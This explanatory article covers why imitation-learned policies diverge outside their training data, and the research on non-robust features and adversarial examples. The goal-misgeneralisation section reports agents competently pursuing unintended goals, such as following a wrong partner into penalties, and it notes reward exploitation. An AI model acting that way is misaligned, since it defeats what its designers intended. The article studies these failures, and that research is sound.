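# Why policies learned by imitation diverge from human behaviour outside their training data, and the role of non-robust features

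## Learning from demonstrations and leaving the training distribution

Imitation learning trains a system to copy the decisions of a person, or of another controller that already does the job well. Engineers use it to train robot arms and driving software. The language models behind chatbots begin in much the same way, by learning to predict text that people wrote. Such systems tend to match people closely in the situations their training data covers, but in other situations they can do things no person would do.

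In an early case from 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a small neural network to steer a Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while the program recorded the camera images and his responses to them, then let the network take over. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that this worked until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved to one side, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. After much testing, he found that the network's steering depended on the grass along the roadside, which the bridge lacked. The method did well on ordinary roads. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) reported that his network ALVINN learned in under five minutes to drive a converted Chevy van at up to 20 miles per hour on paved and unpaved roads.

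One advantage of imitation is that nobody has to write down a goal. Reinforcement learning needs one, in the form of a numerical reward that the system learns to earn by trial and error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a learner can exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer never wanted. Some AI safety researchers therefore hoped that an advanced system that only does what a person would do in its place would have human restraint as well as human skill. This depends on the system still imitating people accurately in situations its training data doesn't cover.

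### The behaviour cloning objective

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, usually written π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in situation s. The demonstrator is the person or system whose decisions the policy copies. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which a person controls the robot by joystick or keyboard while a computer stores each situation and the action taken in it. The demonstrator's habits and the recording locations determine which situation-action pairs appear and how often. The probability distribution over these pairs is the training distribution, and inputs that are absent or very rare under it are out of distribution.

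A feature is any function of the input whose value a model can use to predict the action. In an image of a road, the curve of the tarmac and the amount of green in the lower left corner are both features.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the stored pairs by supervised learning. Santana derives the objective from a question about likelihood: if the policy had been choosing, how probable would the demonstrator's M recorded actions be? If the pairs are independent, the answer is the product of the M separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign and dividing by M gives an average loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

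L(θ) = −(1/M) × [ln π(a₁ | s₁) + ln π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ln π(a_M | s_M)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, the loss on that pair is 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 4.61 at 0.01. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, engineers often use the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's instead.

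The formula contains only the probabilities of recorded actions in recorded situations. A situation that never came up contributes no term, so training does not directly constrain what the policy does there. The formula also omits the demonstrator's reasons, so the loss on a pair is the same whichever feature produced the right action. Each pair counts separately, regardless of where the action leads. More data of the same kind would not fix these problems. Given unlimited pairs and a flexible enough network, the best policy would match the demonstrator's probabilities in every situation the demonstrator visits, but it could do anything elsewhere.

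The training data doesn't fully determine what a policy does elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters θ can both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the kinds of function the network learns most easily and on chance, such as its random initial parameters.

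### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a camera image contains only two features: the direction the road bends and the direction the edge of the grass bends. The human driver steers by the road. In the training data, grass lines every road, so the two features always agree.

| Road bends | Grass edge bends | Share of training pairs | Driver steers | Road rule | Grass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
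| left | left | 50% | left | left | left |
| right | right | 50% | right | right | right |
| left | right | none | left | left | right |
| right | left | none | right | right | left |

If each rule gives its preferred action a probability of 0.99, both have the same loss of 0.01 on the training pairs. The standard check is held-out accuracy, the share of correct actions on examples that the engineers set aside before training. Those examples come from the same grassy roads, so both rules score 100%. Where the grass no longer lines up with the road, the road rule gives the driver's action a probability of 0.99 and the grass rule gives it 0.01.

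The data covers only two of the four rows, so four rules match it perfectly, including one that always steers left when the cues disagree. With five two-valued cues that always agree in training, the number of matching rules rises to 2³⁰, a little over a billion.

Real cues usually disagree in some cases, but rare disagreements are easy to miss. If grass and road disagreed in one pair in a thousand, the grass rule would still score 99.9% on held-out data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, observe that more data reduces a robot policy's reliance on such correlations only when it adds the relevant variation. A few hundred pictures of bridges could distinguish the two rules, even though another million pictures of grassy lanes would not.

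Vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, provide a real version of the example. A policy that finds the requested object in the image and one that goes to where that object usually stands will make the same reach, as long as nobody has moved the object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models they tested almost always went to the old place. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

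Both rules operate inside π0.5. The researchers blocked the internal route by which the instruction affects movement without passing through the image. In familiar scenes the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts, so success there had been almost no evidence about that route. When objects were moved, the same block raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200. These figures use a stricter count than the one that gave 42.

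The usual tests could not have exposed this. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for these models, tests them with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as in training. Only the starting positions shift, by amounts too small to notice. Models can score above 90% on LIBERO, yet when the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed on the spot where the bottle normally stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made nearly the same movements as before. A higher success rate may therefore mean only that a policy applies a shortcut more consistently, as *PerturBot* (2026) argues. That paper proposes a measure that also requires the action to change when task-relevant evidence changes.

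### How does a policy leave the training distribution?

The world may change around the policy, as it did with Pomerleau's bridge and the missing bottle. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can differ between training and use: where an episode starts, how the state of the world turns into observations, how the machinery carries out a chosen action, how the world responds, and what earns reward. A cloned driving policy doesn't use a reward, but it could encounter a new city, a dirty lens, a worn steering column or an icy road. Coping with one of these changes is not evidence that the policy can cope with another. None of the studies the paper mapped had tested a change in observations or in how actions are carried out.

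A policy's own actions can also take it into situations outside its training data, even if the environment stays the same. If a demonstrator always kept to the middle of the lane and the policy drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the recording contains no image from that position and no example of steering back. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a gap in the data's coverage, distinct from changes in the environment. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) attributes the problem to evaluation, because engineers measure action prediction on one distribution and running the policy can change that distribution. Over a long run, one error can lead to another.

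An agent can also leave its training distribution by succeeding. Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent in a simple game, where it earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to collecting apples once the monsters were gone.

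Finally, somebody may choose an input to cause an error. An image that would appear by chance once in a billion frames hardly matters in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Scientific American describes work from 2014 by Jeff Clune's team, who produced abstract patterns that image classifiers labelled as everyday things, such as black and yellow stripes as a school bus and wiggly lines as a starfish. Networks trained on different data gave the patterns the same labels. Adversarial examples are usually ordinary inputs with changes too small for people to notice. One explanation is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are cues that predict well on ordinary data but that a small, chosen change can reverse.

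### Incompetent and competent divergence

A policy can fail in different ways outside its training distribution. Shah and colleagues studied another agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, not behaviour cloning, but it learned to follow a scripted partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead kept the view normal and substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles skilfully but followed its partner to the wrong spheres. It kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included them.

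Getting stuck is incompetent divergence, or capability misgeneralisation, because the agent's skill breaks down. An agent that follows the wrong guide still has the skill but uses it to do something people did not want, which is competent divergence, or goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the model could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other task. Their definition does not require the system to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

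Competent divergence can do more harm than incompetent divergence. An agent acting at random among the spheres would usually end with a reward of 0 or 1, while the faithful follower ended well below zero. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) explains that an agent with its skills intact can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. The two kinds of divergence also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of the world. Making the model more accurate should reduce incompetent errors, but if the policy ranks outcomes wrongly, it also makes the policy better at bringing about the wrong ones.

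Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran language models many times on the same questions and coding tasks and split the error into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which does not. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the frontier models they tested date from 2025, and bias is an imperfect proxy for competence, since a network that swerved at every bridge would show pure bias without pursuing any goal.

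An imitator trained without any reward can also remain competent while departing from the intended behaviour. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters in an expression and then evaluates it. The model continued correctly when there were one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with a question about the value of 6 and answered 8 after getting a reply. The ten samples fit both a rule of asking for whatever is missing and a rule of always asking something before answering.

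## Non-robust features: the definition and the evidence

People could see the roadside grass that Pomerleau's network steered by, once they knew to look for it, but image classifiers also use patterns too faint for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to non-robust features, which are real regularities in the data. Many researchers had treated these examples as malfunctions, caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

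Their experiments use classifiers, which predict an image's label where a cloned policy would predict the demonstrator's action.

### Usefulness and robustness

Take a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature f turn each image x into a number. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which makes features comparable. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

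E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over the data distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so usefulness is the correlation between them.

The second definition adds an attacker, who may make any change δ from an allowed set Δ, such as all changes below a certain size. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

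The minimum is the worst the attacker can do to the feature on each image separately. A useful feature is non-robust if the average of these minimums is below zero, meaning the attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes to the input Δ allows, and researchers usually choose changes that people don't notice. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon". A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a cue for a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

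Ordinary training depends only on usefulness. The simplest loss in the 2019 paper is for a classifier that adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight w, plus a constant b:

L = −E[y · (b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …)]

When we multiply this out, the first feature contributes −w₁ × E[y · f₁(x)], which is minus its weight times its usefulness. This term doesn't depend on robustness. If the shape of an ear and a faint texture are equally useful, the same weight on either one lowers the loss by the same amount. The logarithmic loss used in behaviour cloning has no term for robustness either. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each x with the loss on the worst x + δ, so relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse increases the loss.

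The formal definition is somewhat looser than the idea behind it, because a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues point out that such mixtures could not have produced their experimental results, since a classifier that learned only the fragile part would fail on new images.

### One strong cue and 400 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains why faint cues can matter so much. It uses a model of data in which one cue usually matches the label and many others are barely related to it.

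Suppose the strong cue is +1 or −1 and equals the label y 95% of the time. There are also 400 weak cues, each a random number with mean 0.15y and standard deviation 1, so the sign of each matches the label only 56% of the time. Averaging all 400 leaves the mean at 0.15y but divides the standard deviation by √400, or 20, to 0.05. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy would therefore do better with the weak cues than with the strong one.

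An attacker who can move every cue by up to 0.3 towards the wrong class can change the mean of each weak cue from 0.15y to −0.15y. This shift is less than a third of each weak cue's noise, so a single one hardly looks different, but their average is now right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong cue moves from 1 to 0.7, or from −1 to −0.7, and keeps its sign.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy after the shift |
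|---|---|---|
| Strong cue only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak cues | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best weighting of all 401 for unaltered data | 99.9% | 0.6% |

The attacker can reduce the strong cue's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.60, and a weak cue's from 0.15 to −0.15. Combining all the cues helps little, because on a typical input the weak ones together supply about six times as much evidence as the strong one, and after the shift that evidence favours the wrong class.

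Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the problem in this model, even with unlimited training data. If the strong cue is right with probability p and a classifier makes errors on a fraction e of the unaltered data, its accuracy under attack is at most e × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 this is 19e, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. The factor of 19 arises because an input with a correct strong cue and reversed weak cues looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong cue is wrong. A classifier must give both the same label, so it can get the first right only by getting the second wrong, and the second is 19 times rarer.

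### A dataset with only robust features

The model shows that non-robust features could explain adversarial examples. To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues needed to separate them from robust ones. They could not edit features directly, so they used trained networks to rebuild the training images. Most of the work used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, horses and ships.

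They built the robust dataset as follows:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training. The activations in its second-to-last layer served as a list of the features it used.
2. For each training image x, they drew another training image at random, regardless of its class.
3. They adjusted the pixels of this second image in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x.
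4. They stored the result with the label of x.

In each rebuilt image, the features that the adversarially trained network used had about the same values as in x. The other features mostly kept their values from the randomly drawn image, which were unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on the rebuilt images with standard training and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using an ordinarily trained network in step 1.

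The attacks in the table change an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.25 or 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training of the network under test | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
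| Ordinary, images rebuilt from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third network was trained without adversarial examples, yet it withstood attacks that almost completely defeated the first. Both networks were trained the same way, so the difference came from the data. The third network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap arose because rebuilt images differ from ordinary photographs. Under the smaller attack, the third network was 62.5% accurate on rebuilt test images and about 48% accurate on the originals.

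### Training on images that look mislabelled

The robust dataset left open whether non-robust features are good enough to classify images without any others. For this, Ilyas and colleagues made two more datasets, in which the visible content of an image would not help a network learn the correct label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. They gave each image a target class. In one dataset the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so that every frog had the target "horse".
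3. They searched for a change of length at most 0.5 that made the network classify the image as the target.
4. They stored the changed image with the target as its label and discarded the original label.
5. They trained a new network on these pairs from scratch, then tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the training set in step 5 looks like a collection of mislabelled images, such as frogs labelled as horses. The researchers also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection grouped into nine classes such as dog, bird and fish.

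| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The fixed-target result is more surprising because any visible cue in that dataset works against the correct answer. The shape of a frog always went with the label "horse", so a network that learned from shapes would call real frogs horses. Random targets only remove the link between shape and label, and they can leave a little useful information behind, since a change meant to suggest a horse may make the image look slightly like one.

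Another control supports this reading. When an adversarially trained network produced the changes for the fixed-target dataset, a network trained on that dataset gave the correct label on only 5.8% of test photographs and the next class in the list on 65.5%, as it would if it had learned from visible shapes. With changes from an ordinary network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%. On a separately collected test set, the networks trained on relabelled images also reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with fixed ones, so it is unlikely that the researchers had tuned them to peculiarities of the first test set.

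Later teams reproduced the effect, but its size varied. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 46.8% and 21.9%. All four figures are above chance, but they don't give a stable estimate of how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features. A network trained on both robust and non-robust features may also weight the non-robust ones quite differently from a network that has only those to learn from.

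### How wrong labels can teach the right classes

Kumano and colleagues explain the result by listing visible and invisible features separately. A few rows of a relabelled dataset might look like this:

| Visible features | Invisible features | Label in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | Horse | Horse |
| Frog | Cat | Cat |
| Horse | Frog | Frog |
| Cat | Horse | Horse |

The labels look wrong to a person, but they match the invisible features in every training example. The visible features don't reliably predict the label, so training favours a rule based on the invisible ones. This rule also classifies an unaltered photograph of a horse correctly, because the photograph contains both the visible and the invisible features of a horse.

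The explanation assumes that an adversarial change really contains features of the target class. Kumano and colleagues proved this for a simple network with one hidden layer and two classes, on the assumption that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another, as random points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be. Once trained, such a network classifies a new image z by the sign of

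λ₁y₁⟨x₁, z⟩ + λ₂y₂⟨x₂, z⟩ + … + λ_N y_N⟨x_N, z⟩

Here ⟨x, z⟩ measures how closely images x and z match, pixel by pixel, and each λ is a positive weight. The network in effect compares z with every training image and takes a weighted vote. The most efficient way to push the vote towards +1 is to add a little of every positive training image and subtract a little of every negative one. The resulting change looks like noise but is a faint composite of the whole training set.

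When a second network learns from images with random target labels, its vote combines contributions from the original images and from the changes added to them. The original images' contributions mostly cancel because their labels are random. The added changes all contribute in the same direction, because an image with target +1 contains the composite, an image with target −1 contains its negative, and each is multiplied by its label. For a typical test image, the contribution from the original images grows no faster than d/N and the contribution from the added changes grows as d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values and N is the number of training images. With enough images, the composite dominates and the second network makes the same decisions as the first.

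The proof requires changes that shrink as the dataset grows, whereas experiments keep them at a fixed size. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) removes the restriction on the data and proves a similar result for wide two-layer networks. To rule out information leaking from photographs, Kumano and colleagues also tested the theory by adding adversarial changes to random noise and training networks on that alone. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the networks then recognised 28% to 33% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 they did no better than chance.

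Features that people cannot see may still be related to the ones they can. Springer and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the random-target images did better than chance on test images rebuilt to contain only robust features. They infer that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger patterns that people can recognise, perhaps a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Why adversarial examples transfer between models

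An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even if the second has a different architecture and learned from different samples. An attacker can therefore prepare an input on their own network and use it against one they can't inspect. In the model with 400 weak cues, adversarial examples transfer because any accurate classifier trained on the same distribution will rely on those cues, so moving them all towards the wrong class will mislead every such classifier.

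To test whether real networks work this way, Ilyas and colleagues took the fixed-target dataset, which they had made with a network design called ResNet-50, and trained five other designs on it. A design that tends to learn the same non-robust features as ResNet-50 should learn well from this dataset and be more easily fooled by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The designs that scored higher after training on the dataset were also fooled more often. Five designs are a small sample, and a third factor might affect both results. However, the researchers also cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that did not transfer to other networks and found that a classifier could not learn from them.

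Models trained on the same task may use different features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which two models receive different halves of the input. An adversarial example that alters only the first model's half would not affect the second model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features learned from labels are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. A pattern that many classifiers use may therefore not be useful for every kind of learning from the same images.

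Adversarially trained networks complicate the explanation further. Springer and colleagues found that these networks were better than ordinary ones at producing adversarial examples that fooled other networks, even though they make less use of non-robust features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same result and suggests that the changes to the image disrupt visible features that most networks share. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the sensitive regions of an image overlapped among adversarially trained classifiers but hardly at all among ordinary ones. Shared non-robust features can therefore explain some transfer, but visible features seem to cause some of it too. Some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features at all, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues and Ilyas and colleagues had allowed.

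### The data's geometry and the attacker's

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case in which they could calculate vulnerability exactly. The two classes are Gaussian clouds of points centred at μ and −μ. They share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the points spread less, because a small difference there is better evidence of the class.

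Suppose the data vary along two directions. Along the first, the class centres lie at +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Along the second, they lie at +0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.02. The formula gives a score of 4x₁ + 250x₂, which is 29 at the centre of the positive class. If an attacker moves a point from that centre by 0.2 along the first direction, the score falls by only 0.8. A move of the same size along the second direction lowers the score by 50, to −21, because it takes the point from one class's centre to the other's along that direction.

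Both moves are equally long to the attacker, who measures plain Euclidean distance. The classifier's distances depend on the spread of the data, so the move along the second direction is 25 times as large by its measure. Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability comes from this mismatch. In a version where the attacker pays a price C for larger changes, the additional loss from attack is

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

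Here I is the identity matrix, d is the number of directions, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a given total variance, the loss is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction. For example, with C = 2 and two directions, the loss is 6 when both variances are 1, and about 36 when they are 1.4 and 0.6.

Adversarial training reduces the mismatch. The classifier still learns the true centres, but its estimate of the covariance becomes a blend of the true matrix and the identity. As the attacker's budget grows, this estimate increasingly overstates the variance along narrow directions, so the classifier gives them less weight. When the blending strength λ in the paper's formula is 25, the two variances in the example rise from 0.25 and 0.0004 to about 0.33 and 0.044. The score becomes roughly 3.1x₁ + 2.3x₂, and a move of 0.2 along the second direction no longer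 changes the classification of a typical point.

These results concern idealised data and may not carry over to real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, on one simple Gaussian task, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even if an attacker's changes leave almost all its training data effectively mislabelled. This does not happen with CIFAR-10. The Gaussian case makes the mechanism precise, but the evidence that photographs contain non-robust features comes from the relabelling experiments.

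A network can sometimes become robust without losing accuracy. In the example with 400 weak cues it must lose some, but only because the strong cue is wrong 5% of the time. If that cue were always right, a classifier could rely on it alone and be both perfectly accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-feature dataset where this is also possible. Many boundaries separate its classes perfectly, and ordinary training finds one that a small change to an input can cross, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove for a small network and structured data that adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust features. On full-sized datasets of real images, adversarial training has usually reduced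 ordinary accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues found that it could increase accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits.

### Medical images and unmodified photographs

The 2019 experiments used everyday photographs and tested robustness only against deliberate attacks. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on medical images and added a test with ordinary image damage. The images, all 32 by 32 pixels, came from five MedMNIST datasets covering tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound.

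For each dataset, the researchers trained three networks of the same design. The first learned from the original images in the ordinary way. The second used adversarial training, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. The third learned only from adversarial examples with random target labels, in which each pixel was changed by at most 4 of 255 levels. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that common classes don't dominate.

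The third network did well above chance on every dataset. It reached 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. A radiologist would have judged the third network's training labels to be random. On unaltered test images, the ordinary network was the most accurate of the three on every dataset, and the adversarially trained network was 2 to 12 percentage points behind it.

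The order changed when the researchers blurred the images, altered their contrast, added noise or compressed them:

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | about 0% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | about 0% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

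The retinal task has four classes, so 27.7% is barely better than guessing. On four of the five datasets, adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 percentage points. The definition of a non-robust feature covers only changes that an attacker chooses, so it does not imply this result. In these images, many cues that an attacker could reverse also failed under corruption that no attacker had chosen.

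The exception was the chest X-rays, where even the network trained only on non-robust features did well on corrupted images. Mouton and colleagues did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy images, which might have closed part of the gap. Their corruptions were artificial, and they did not test other network designs or images from other hospitals.

Non-robust features can also cause a network to misclassify unaltered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. Depending on the pair of networks, only the ordinary one was right on about 7% to 20% of the images, and only the adversarially trained one on about 3% to 5%. For one pair, only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 photographs. When the researchers removed fine detail from these, the ordinary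 network classified 31.8% of them correctly, which suggests that the detail had caused those errors. Some of that improvement would have occurred anyway, because the researchers had selected photographs the network got wrong, and any change to the images that changes its answers will correct a few. Trimming 2% from the edges, for instance, moved 738 photographs out of the group and 873 new ones into it.

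## Other explanations of adversarial examples

The relabelling experiments showed that some adversarial changes, but not necessarily all, contain features from which a new network can learn. Researchers have also proposed that adversarial examples arise from defects in a particular network, interference between the features a network stores, or the enormous range of images that a network assigns to a class.

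Whether adversarial examples come from defects in the network or from useful non-robust features affects what better training could achieve. If they came only from defects, more data and cleaner training would gradually remove them, and a cloned policy might come to rely on the same cues as the demonstrator. But a network without defects would still use useful non-robust features, because they improve its predictions.

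### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two possible reasons why a network is sensitive to a pattern. The pattern may predict the class of real images, or the network may have picked up a pattern unrelated to those classes, perhaps by overfitting a small sample. A new network could learn to classify real photographs from adversarial changes only if the patterns predict the class.

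Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single network. An ordinary attack alters an image step by step, each time in the direction that makes the wrong class more probable for the network under attack. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and required each step to also keep those ten predicting the right class. A pattern that networks in general associate with the wrong class would have changed the predictions of all eleven, so the attack had to use something peculiar to the network it targeted.

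The table compares the two attacks when each colour value may change by at most 8 of 255 levels. The last two columns repeat the fixed-target experiment, in which every frog is labelled "horse".

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | New network trained on the changed images: gives the true class | Same network: gives the next class in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
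| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to classify images by their visible shapes, so it labelled real frogs as horses. Even with the ordinary attack, the new network learned less in Nakkiran's experiment than in the 2019 experiment, where it predicted the true class more often than the next class.

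Bugs can also arise when the data contain no fragile cues. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images that were either all black, with pixel values near −1, or all white, with values near +1. The images had slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. Average brightness separates the two classes even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. The network was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the images, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels required its output to change steeply between nearly identical images. Recordings of human decisions also contain occasional mistakes, so a policy that fits every recorded decision could acquire bugs in the same way.

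Nakkiran also objects to the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that matches it on all real data but differs elsewhere. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so the definition describes the functions a network might compute as well as the data.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the experimental result. They had meant to claim only that fixing every bug would still leave the adversarial examples caused by useful features, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs.

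### Leakage from visible features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the relabelling evidence. When the target labels were random, the new network might have learned partly from faint visible features of the target class that the attack added.

Goh measured the effect using ten features from a robust linear classifier, which are simple enough that their robustness can be proved. A classifier trained on the random-target images using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.3% for the unrestricted network in the 2019 paper. More complex robust features might leak more, so 23.5% is a minimum. On the fixed-target images, where visible features mislead, the same method reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 2019 paper's fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though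 its accuracy was lower.

### How often do attacks find bugs?

Nakkiran had to search for bugs deliberately. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* examined how often ordinary attacks produce them by comparing the attacked network with four others of the same design. The researchers measured how far an adversarial change moved the four networks' average prediction, then divided by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the change moved the prediction as far as replacing a real image of a frog with one of a horse would. A score near 0 means the change hardly moved the prediction, and the researchers count such an example as a bug.

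This table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1:

| Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32 | not reported | 3.5% |

Most of the smallest successful attacks on an ordinary network use bugs, but almost no attacks do at a perturbation size of 8 levels, which is the usual size in CIFAR-10 research.

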